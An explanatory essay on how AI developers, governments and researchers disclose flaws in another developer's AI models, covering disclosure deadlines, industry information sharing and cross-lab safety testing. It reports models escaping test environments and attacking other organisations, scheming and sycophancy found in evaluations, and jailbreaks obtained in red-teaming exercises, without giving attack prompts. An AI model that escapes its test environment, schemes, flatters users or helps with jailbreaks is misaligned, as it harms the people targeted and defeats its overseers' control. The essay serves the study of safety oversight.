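# Private and public warnings about another AI developer's unsafe conduct

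## Who warns whom, and through which channels

A company that tests a competitor's new AI model may find a way past the model's safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that keep it from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously. The company must then decide whether to tell only the competitor, share the finding with a closed group of AI firms that have agreed to keep such information confidential, tell a government in confidence, or publish. Amazon's researchers were in roughly this position in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and the US government learned of their report.

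Governments and independent researchers face the same choice, and the AI field has no settled custom for making it. In software security, researchers who find a flaw in a program have for about thirty years commonly told its maker first and published later, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed extending this practice to the wider failings of AI models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and judged the field to be decades behind software security. Researchers who came to them after finding a flaw in several companies' models mainly asked where to report it.

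### The parties

The warner is the company, government or outside researcher who raises a concern about someone else's AI system. The warned developer is the organisation whose system or conduct the concern is about. An affected third party is anyone else who could protect themselves if told, such as a business that has built a product on the model or an organisation whose computers the model has broken into. A government can fill any of these roles, and it also receives warnings because it may have the power to investigate or order changes.

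Software security involves similar roles. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps coordinate the repair of software flaws, lists the main ones in *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A finder discovers the flaw and a reporter notifies the vendor (often the same person does both). A deployer has to install the repair, and a coordinator helps the others work together. The deployer's role changes most with AI. A customer can install a patch for an ordinary program, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot repair it and can only restrict its use or stop using it. If users have downloaded a model, the developer can issue a better version but cannot recall the copies.

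One organisation can hold several of these roles. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon was both a competitor and a business partner of Anthropic, the developer it warned. Amazon develops its own models and also sells access to Anthropic's through its cloud service.

### The four channels

A private warning reaches only the developer, a closed group of firms or a government. Anyone can read a public warning, including customers, rivals, legislators and attackers.

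Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run reporting forms for their own systems, which a warner can use to reach the developer alone. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw. A warner who wants every affected firm to know therefore has to write to each of them. Anonymity may matter to a researcher who depends on the warned developer for access or funding, but only 3 of the 12 surveyed reporting systems accept anonymous reports, and Anthropic's is the only one of those run by a developer.

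The most developed closed group is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information, starting with six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block); threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as strengthening their own safeguards or designing tests, and the list does not include alerting customers. A warning shared within the group reaches the developer it concerns only if that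 developer is a member.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. The office now takes these reports confidentially through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The legal definition is narrow. Three of its four kinds of incident require that harm has already happened, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that had only found a jailbreak in a rival's model would usually have nothing to report under this definition, though it could still approach officials informally.

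European law provides two routes for warnings. A company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has broken its duties under the AI Act, including those on documentation, cybersecurity and, for the most advanced models, evaluation. A competitor that does not build on the model has no such right. Under *Article 90*, the Act's scientific panel may also send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

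People can issue a public warning without filing a form or going through a gatekeeper. In 2025, researchers at other companies publicly criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing a model without a published safety report. A public warning can name a danger without revealing the method.

| Channel | Who learns what | Who can then act | Who can check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The warned developer learns the full finding; its customers and rivals learn nothing | The developer can repair, restrict or withdraw the model | The developer, and any expert it chooses to consult |
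| A closed group of firms | Members learn the finding, under limits on its use; the warned developer learns it if it belongs | Members can look for the same flaw in their own models and repair it | Technical staff at the member firms |
| A government in confidence | Officials learn what the warner gives them; the developer learns what officials or the warner pass on | Officials can question the developer and, where the law allows, restrict the model | Government testers, and the developer if it sees the evidence |
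| The public | Everyone learns of the danger, and of the method too if the warner publishes it | Customers can protect themselves, rivals can repair their own models, legislators can respond, attackers can exploit the flaw | Any outside expert, if the warning has enough detail |

When a claim is made in confidence, an independent check depends on who chooses to share the evidence, and with whom. Anthropic gave Amazon's report on Fable 5 to Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security. Moussouris then said that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). She was an outside expert, but Anthropic, whose model the report concerned, had chosen her.

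A warner can also use several channels in turn. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is a rare case of a possible warner putting its rules in writing, although it covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, not the conduct of other AI developers. OpenAI first reports privately to the software's maker. It may then go to government cybersecurity agencies or the public without the maker's consent, for example if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, if the maker does not respond, or if disclosure is essential to protect other people's safety. It does not commit to a strict timetable. The order of these steps matters because a warner can still publish after a private report but cannot take back a method once it is public.

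### What the warning is about

How a warning should be handled depends a good deal on whether it concerns a technical flaw that attackers could exploit, missing tests or safeguards, or an incident that has already hurt someone.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed. If attackers could exploit the flaw, the warning itself can be dangerous, because a description detailed enough to convince the developer may also be detailed enough for an attacker to use. The danger depends partly on what the flaw makes possible. A narrow jailbreak elicits one specific behaviour from a model, while a universal one elicits a wide range of harmful behaviours. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed way to describe the severity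 of a jailbreak, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one.

Soon afterwards Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and the choice of channel enters directly into the score. The scale adds up four ratings:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attack tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
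- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

A technique that is already public gets the full score on the last of these, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity, unless it gives attackers nothing beyond what they already have. In that case the scoring stops and the finding counts as informational, however widely it is known. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would score zero, since every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is a draft by a company whose own models it would grade, and a developer has obvious reasons to prefer that reporters keep quiet. Even so, secrecy protects people only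 while the method would give attackers something new.

A warning about missing tests or safeguards raises fewer of these difficulties. Attackers may learn from it which model is worth trying, but not how to attack it. The harder problem is finding evidence, because outsiders can rarely see what a developer did before release. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new model, and the largest of them must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Anyone can notice that a report is missing, but it is much harder to tell whether the tests behind a published report were any good, particularly as the state lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets or security. The existing private channels are also poorly suited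 to such complaints. The Frontier Model Forum agreement covers weaknesses, threats and capabilities, but has no category for a firm that released a model too hastily.

An incident is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. People may need to act at once, for example by securing a breached network, and finding out who else is already affected matters more than whether an attacker might one day use the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Sharing information is continuous and goes in several directions. Reporting an incident follows a specific event and normally goes one way, to an authority. Responding to an incident means containing the damage in real time. The Forum argues that near misses and weak signals should be shared voluntarily, because too broad a duty to report would make serious cases harder to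 spot and firms wary of sharing at all. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, but its worry about volume is reasonable.

A single case can belong under more than one of these headings. Longpre and colleagues designed a reporting form with separate questions near the start about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. A reporter may well answer yes to both. The warner can then tell the victims what happened and give the method of exploiting the flaw only to the developer.

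### Whistleblowers and self-reports

Whistleblowing resembles a warning about another organisation, but the law treats it differently. A whistleblower works for the organisation in question, sees its internal records and risks losing their job. California law forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the gravest risks when, with reasonable cause, they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to journalists or the public. A competitor does not risk losing a job at the developer it warns about, but it cannot see internal records and must usually argue from the model's behaviour and what the developer has published.

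The California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident involving their own models within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not require a company to report an incident it learns of at a rival. The state office must review reports from these developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so an academic who sends in a warning has no assurance that anyone will look into it. Outsiders will not see the warning either, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests and provides only for anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

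### Three disputed questions

People who favour different channels disagree first about which one changes the warned developer's behaviour. A developer might fix a problem after a private warning because the fix is cheap and avoids embarrassment, or might ignore the warning because nobody else knows about it. Public criticism and government attention bring more pressure, but they may also lead a company to defend itself instead of repairing the model.

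There is reason to doubt a competitor's warning, because the competitor gains if customers leave the other developer or a regulator delays its launch. But the competitor may also be one of the few organisations with the skill and computing power to find the flaw.

The remaining dispute is over how long it is justifiable to keep a warning private, and who is entitled to decide. Until the developer repairs the system, customers and bystanders keep relying on something the warner knows to be unsafe, but telling them may also alert attackers. These questions are as contested for AI as they once were for software.

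## The case for telling the developer first, with a deadline

Usually only the developer of an unsafe AI system can repair it, and publishing a detailed warning before the repair helps attackers find the flaw. Supporters of coordinated disclosure therefore want whoever finds the flaw to tell the developer first. They also want a deadline after which the finder publishes whether or not a fix exists, because a developer can put off the repair with little consequence to itself while the flaw is secret. Almost all the experience with such deadlines comes from software security, where they grew out of a long dispute.

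### How deadlines came about

In the 1990s many security researchers practised full disclosure, posting the details of a flaw to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq soon after finding it. They argued that vendors ignored private reports and that people running the software had a right to know about the threat. Vendors replied that each posting helped attackers before users had any defence, and that the software's maker should decide when to publish.

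CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, took a position between the two. In a message to Bugtraq, CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still includes this rule and gives reasons for rejecting both extremes. Large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, and announcing a flaw that nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety. But keeping quiet until a fix exists does not work either, because other people often find and publish the same flaws, and researchers who see no responsible route to publication tend to go public on their own to pressure the vendor.

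Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, adopted deadlines after its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade (Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some reports never led to a fix. The team also saw growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, which made the delays more dangerous.

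### From report to publication

The finder first sends the vendor's security contact a report with enough technical detail for the vendor's engineers to reproduce the flaw. Project Zero states its deadline in this first message. A finder who wants help can go to CERT/CC instead. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says the centre checks the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to reach the vendor. It normally counts the 45 days from the first attempt at contact, so a vendor cannot delay the deadline by failing to answer.

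The vendor then acknowledges the report and either confirms the flaw or disputes it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company handles flaws it finds in other people's software. If the software's maintainers do not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It generally accepts the maintainers' view of how severe the flaw is, unless it has credible evidence to the contrary, such as signs that attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC does not try to settle such disagreements and publishes the vendor's statement with its own notice.

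While the vendor works on a fix, the finder has to decide who else to tell. CERT/CC tells trusted parties who can contribute to the solution, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. Project Zero refuses requests for early access by default, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Since 2025 it has instead announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected, without giving technical details.

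On the deadline the finder publishes. The main policies now differ a good deal in how long they allow:

| Organisation | Standard deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Likely to publish sooner |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days |
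| OpenAI | None by default | May publish without the maker's consent |

### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Google's Project Zero changed its disclosure rule in November 2026. Under its previous *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch on day 83, the details stayed private until day 113 to give users time to install it. The details now come out on day 90. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team has also abolished the 14-day grace period for fixes that were nearly ready.

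The reasons Silvanovich (2026) gave on Project Zero's behalf in *Policy and Disclosure* all concern large language models. The models help attackers find flaws and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. They can also work out an attack from a patch so quickly that the team now treats the delay as zero. The team itself now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it has little time to negotiate over each one.

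Some evidence supports the claim about rediscovery. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's reward programme for outside researchers receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. The same article describes a researcher who agreed with distributors of the Linux operating system to keep a flaw secret for five days. Other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch.

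OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the same trend. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it expected AI to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, and left its disclosure timelines open-ended because such bugs might need longer collaboration to fix. Anthropic, which like Google shortened its deadlines in November 2026, argued that models can also help write the fixes, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Both arguments may hold for different vendors, since a large company can put more engineers and computing power on a fix, while a volunteer who maintains a free software library mostly cannot.

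Vendors have met most of Project Zero's deadlines. Up to July 2025, they had fixed 95.5% of flaws before the team published them, including fixes made during the grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws the team had reported since it introduced the grace period in 2015, vendors fixed 1,629, or about 85%, within 90 days and another 238 during the two-week grace period.

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a running list of the team's reports, has more recent figures. By 3 November, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of its 2026 reports. Vendors had closed 37 of these on time (about 80%) and 3 late. The other 6 were still open, 5 of them in Google's own products. A closed report usually means a fix, though sometimes it means the vendor decided not to make one. Only 21 of the 46 were closed within 60 days, and 15 within 30. Vendors with 90 days have little reason to finish in 30, so the list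 does not show how fast they could work under pressure. But many will have to work much faster than they do now.

Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden switch would hand unfixed bugs to attackers, and that a harsh deadline might lead them to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones. The team responded by phasing the change in over 14 months. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, warned that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". There is some evidence for this worry. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling the company, but the backlog is still very large. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that when Anthropic shortened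 its deadlines for future reports, it gave maintainers 30 extra days on serious bugs that were already overdue.

### Why a vendor left alone fixes too late

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, used an economic model to analyse the choice of deadline. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, decides how many days, *T*, to keep a flaw secret. The vendor knows *T* and chooses *τ*, the day it releases the patch. The cost of developing the patch, *C*(*τ*), falls the longer the vendor takes. Users' losses from attacks, *L*(*τ*, *T*), grow the longer the patch takes, and they grow faster if the flaw becomes public before it is patched.

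The vendor and society then minimise different sums:

- The vendor minimises *C*(*τ*) + *λL*(*τ*, *T*).
- Society minimises *C*(*τ*) + *L*(*τ*, *T*).

The vendor bears a share *λ* of users' losses, for example through lost sales or a damaged reputation. Because this share is normally less than one, the vendor gives too little weight to the harm that delay does to users and releases the patch later than is best for society. A deadline corrects this by giving the vendor more to lose from delay. Once the flaw is public, users' losses rise steeply and the vendor bears its share of the increase.

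As an invented example, suppose a patch released on day *τ* costs 3,600/*τ* thousand dollars to develop, or $60,000 for day 60 and $120,000 for day 30. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who discover it on their own cost users $1,000 a day. Once it is public and unpatched, attacks cost users $16,000 a day. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

If the flaw stays secret for good, each day of delay costs the vendor only $250. One more day of delay saves it about 3,600/*τ*² thousand dollars in development costs, and this saving does not fall to $250 until day 120, so the vendor releases the patch then. Society would compare the saving with the full $1,000 a day that users lose, and would want the patch on day 60. The results under four publication rules, in thousands of dollars, are:

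| Publication rule | Patch released | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| After 60 days | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| After 20 days | Day 30 | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| At once | Day 30 | 120 | 480 | 600 |

A 60-day deadline works because missing it would cost the vendor $4,000 a day and save it only about $1,000 a day. The vendor misses a 20-day deadline because on day 20 another day's delay still saves it about $9,000, more than the $4,000 it loses from the publicity. It releases the patch on day 30, after users have been exposed to a publicly known flaw for ten days. Publishing immediately gets the patch out no sooner than day 30 and does users far more harm in the meantime.

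The ranking depends on the numbers. A vendor that bore all of its users' losses would choose day 60 without a deadline. Publishing at once would be best if users who knew of the flaw could avoid more harm, for instance by switching off the affected feature, than attackers could add. The recent shortening of deadlines also fits the model. If independent discovery becomes common enough to raise the losses during secrecy from $1,000 to $4,000 a day, the best date for society moves from day 60 to day 30.

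The model also assumes that a vendor can patch faster by spending more. A maintainer with no money and no staff may miss any deadline that would protect users, and publication then exposes users to harm without getting them a fix any sooner. Researchers have found that disclosure does speed up patches in practice.

### Flaws in models are harder to pin down

Applying this to AI is difficult from the first step, which is showing that there is something to fix. A finder can usually demonstrate an ordinary software bug once, then check after the patch that the attack no longer works. A language model may answer the same request differently from one attempt to the next, and Longpre and colleagues note that it has no clear dividing line between an exploited and an unexploited state.

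At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024). A panel judged whether each report showed that the model fell short of its published documentation. The panel most often rejected reports because they gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing that the model failed systematically.

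The panel introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples and kept the $500 reward for systematic failures. It then received so many jailbreaks that it stopped paying for single examples of them after the first day. One security engineer began with isolated jailbreaks and was frustrated by the rejections, but later demonstrated broader failures and earned $2,350 in all. The higher standard produced better evidence, but it required much more work from the person giving the warning.

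The event also showed how hard it can be to tell which part of a system is at fault. A separate model called WildGuard was supposed to catch harmful requests. The organisers had set it up to send these requests back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of having the system insert a refusal directly, which made jailbreaks easier. A company using the same two models with a stricter arrangement might not have had the problem, so a warning about the model alone would have been misleading. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

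A developer can block one jailbreak prompt and leave a hundred variations of it working, so whether the flaw is fixed is a matter of degree. Project Zero has had a similar problem with ordinary software, and often went back and forth with a vendor several times before agreeing on a bug's status. It now avoids the argument by publishing on a fixed date and describing whatever protection exists by then. A fixed date would suit AI too, since the developer and the warner could go on disagreeing about the repair without delaying publication.

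When users reach a model over the internet, the developer can change it for everyone at once. Customers don't need weeks to install an update, and attackers get no patch to analyze. Both are reasons for a short deadline. It is less clear what the warner should publish when the deadline expires. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed bugs partly by arguing that a typical report covers only one link in an exploit chain, and that attackers must do substantial work to turn it into a usable attack. But a jailbreak written in plain language may work as soon as someone copies it. After the deadline, the warner could reasonably disclose what the model can be made to do, and in which versions, but withhold the prompt.

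### One flaw in several companies' models

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. Telling only one developer then leaves the other companies' users exposed, and that developer may have little interest in helping its competitors.

Existing reporting systems are poorly suited to warning several developers or setting a deadline. Of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations in some way, but someone who wants to reach every affected developer still has to fill in a different form for each. Only CERT/CC and Google ask on their forms whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first. The other forms have no obvious place to state a deadline.

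FLARE-AI is an open-source form for sending one report of an AI flaw to many recipients. Longpre and colleagues built it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It accepts every kind of flaw, and its designers trace this breadth to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and others on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. The reporter fills in as few as six required fields and gets a report in a standard, machine-readable format, which they can keep or send to the developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases they choose. If the report concerns child sexual abuse material, where even possessing the evidence may be a crime, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

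This would remove a lot of clerical work, but it does not set a common deadline or oblige anyone to act. It also lets more people know about an unfixed flaw. FLARE-AI stores no reports by default, which avoids giving attackers one large target, but a report sent to ten companies can leak from any of them. Under its policy for flaws in other people's software, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before it publishes a pattern that affects many projects at once. For a jailbreak shared by several AI developers, the same approach would mean notifying all of them on the same day with the same deadline. Otherwise the slowest company could keep the whole matter secret, or the first one told would gain a head start over its rivals.

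### When the developer ignores the report

Critics of private reporting say that developers ignore the reports, and some researchers say OpenAI at first ignored theirs. DT Next carried reporting by *The New York Times* on two such cases. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had used an Anthropic model to find a way into its systems. The attack could have let them read employees' Slack messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

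In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw to OpenAI that would let someone who had compromised a user's device read the user's entire ChatGPT history. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report made no progress in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle considered low for something so serious.

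OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every security report seriously and acted immediately on the flaws that independent researchers raised, but also acknowledged "a need to move faster". Accounts conflict over how OpenAI first received the reports, though it eventually rewarded both groups. Both flaws were in the software and accounts around OpenAI's models rather than in the models' behavior, so the cases are better evidence of how the company handles outsiders than of how quickly it would repair a model.

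Reports about model behaviour may also go to the wrong address. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models from its security programme and directs reports of jailbreaks to a separate email address. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced researchers struggle to tell which one to use.

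Supporters of deadlines would cite Wardle's experience to argue that a researcher should not need friends inside a company to get an answer. Announcing a publication date gives a researcher some leverage without them. But the threat to publish works only if the developer believes it, and a researcher who depends on the company for access to its models may prefer not to carry it out.

### Missing tests have no patch

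Deadlines fit least well when the complaint is about a developer's conduct. If a company releases a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, a patch cannot fix that decision. The company can run the tests afterwards, restrict the model while it does so, or withdraw it, but people will already have been using it.

Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, two employees privately warned executives by email that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during testing, according to the *Times*. The executives replied that testing had to go as quickly as possible so that the models could launch on time, and the employees said that the company added no security measures. The employees were asking the company to give up time before a launch, a much larger request than fixing a bug, and they set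 no date after which anyone outside would hear about the problem.

A warner can still attach a deadline to such a complaint. For example, a demand that the developer publish a missing safety report within two weeks is clear, and outsiders can check whether it was met. The argument for a long period of secrecy is much weaker, though, because a warning that a company skipped its tests gives attackers no method to copy. The remaining reason to go to the developer first is accuracy. The company may have run the tests without publishing them, and a few days are enough for it to say so. If the developer refuses to run the tests, there is little reason to keep waiting. Under its earlier rules, Project Zero treated a vendor's refusal to fix a bug in much the same way and published the technical details without waiting for the deadline.

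## The case for handling it in confidence among firms

A developer may find it harder to dismiss a warning from its main competitors than one from an outside researcher. Its competitors train similar models, so their engineers can judge whether a reported flaw is real and may already have a fix for it. Much of this knowledge is hard to find outside AI companies. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that these companies do a significant part of the work on testing models for harmful tendencies, and publish it late or not at all.

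Competitors also have a selfish reason to want the problem fixed. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole US nuclear industry, not only the plant's owner. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an AI disaster could turn them against AI developers in the same way. Each developer therefore benefits from the others' caution, but is tempted to save money by being less careful itself.

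The danger would remain even if every developer had good intentions, because the most optimistic one can act alone. Suppose six developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers who compare their evidence before a release may catch the mistake.

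The remaining argument is that people are more candid in confidence. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, and it keeps its reports confidential. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO officials told government auditors they expected plant staff to tell inspectors less if the reports became public. They also expected a utility facing public criticism to become defensive and aim only for the legal minimum. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that AI firms will stop sharing information if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. Both bodies speak for the firms that secrecy protects, but an engineer would plausibly describe a failure more frankly to other engineers than to a journalist.

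### What the AI firms exchange

Before its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had tried sharing information on a smaller scale. It had helped notify researchers at other member firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

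By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A firm that receives a collection of jailbreaks can test its own models against it the same day, which is more useful than a general warning that jailbreaks exist.

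Outsiders can do little to check how well this works. The Forum's page on the exchange, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three publications: the original announcement, the February update and a policy brief from May 2026. The brief says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but none of the three gives an example of a flaw that a member fixed or says how many warnings members have exchanged.

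The agreement offers little help against a member's unsafe conduct because it has no category for a hasty release. A member could report that a rival's model can carry out cyberattacks on its own, since this is a capability of concern. But the permitted uses of shared information do not include pressing another member to delay a release or telling a regulator. A firm that learns of a rival's problem through the Forum apparently cannot raise it outside the Forum, though it still could if it had discovered the problem independently.

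The Forum wants to keep the exchange separate from reporting to governments. It told a workshop in May 2026 that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting", and in its brief it warns against rules under which sharing information would itself trigger a duty to report. This separation may keep the exchange candid, but it means six companies could all know of a serious weakness without any official knowing, unless some other law required one of them to report it.

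xAI is outside the group, as are DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers, so a jailbreak that works on everyone's models would reach only some of the firms that need to fix it. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more direct method. They agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each relaxed some of its filters so that the other could test the models themselves. Both published their findings on 27 August.

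Bowman and colleagues ran Anthropic's tests on four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful tasks, such as planning terrorist attacks, when the models' instructions encouraged it. A direct request was usually enough. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models overall. Every model from both companies except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it agreed too readily with the user.

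OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to catch models inventing facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time and were still often wrong when they did answer. In tests for scheming, meaning deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal, Sonnet 4 and o3 had some of the lowest rates, while Opus 4 did worse when allowed to reason before answering.

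The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to avoid misunderstandings. This was a sensible precaution, because Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using software tools in about 6% of the test conversations, and Anthropic thought its own set-up was almost certainly the cause. A competitor that published such results without asking could easily have blamed the models.

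The exercise could do little to stop an unsafe release, though, because it covered only models already on the market. OpenAI had launched their successor, GPT-5, by the time the findings appeared. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results broadly matched its existing research priorities, so it is hard to tell whether the results changed anything. Such tests also depend on access that either company can withdraw. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools that same month over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

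It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. Anthropic expected closely coordinated testing to remain a small part of its safety work because it took so much organising. Anthropic thought publishing its test materials for anyone to use might be easier to scale.

### How nuclear operators police each other

INPO is the fullest example of companies in the same business handling safety warnings in confidence. Inspectors from INPO and other utilities visit every US reactor about every two years. They grade the plant and present their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. Chief executives then have to answer to one another for poor results. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes a nuclear official as saying that the industry "knows we sink or swim together". *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard history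 of INPO, treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation.

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* describes how, in its first 15 years, the institute persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had dealt with particular safety problems. But in its best-documented confrontation, the institute failed for the first several years.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and told the company's two top executives. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, a 5. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after managers reacted defensively. In April 1986 Pate met the two executives privately to discuss an incident in which operators had mishandled the reactor's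 control rods. That autumn the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the grade to a 4.

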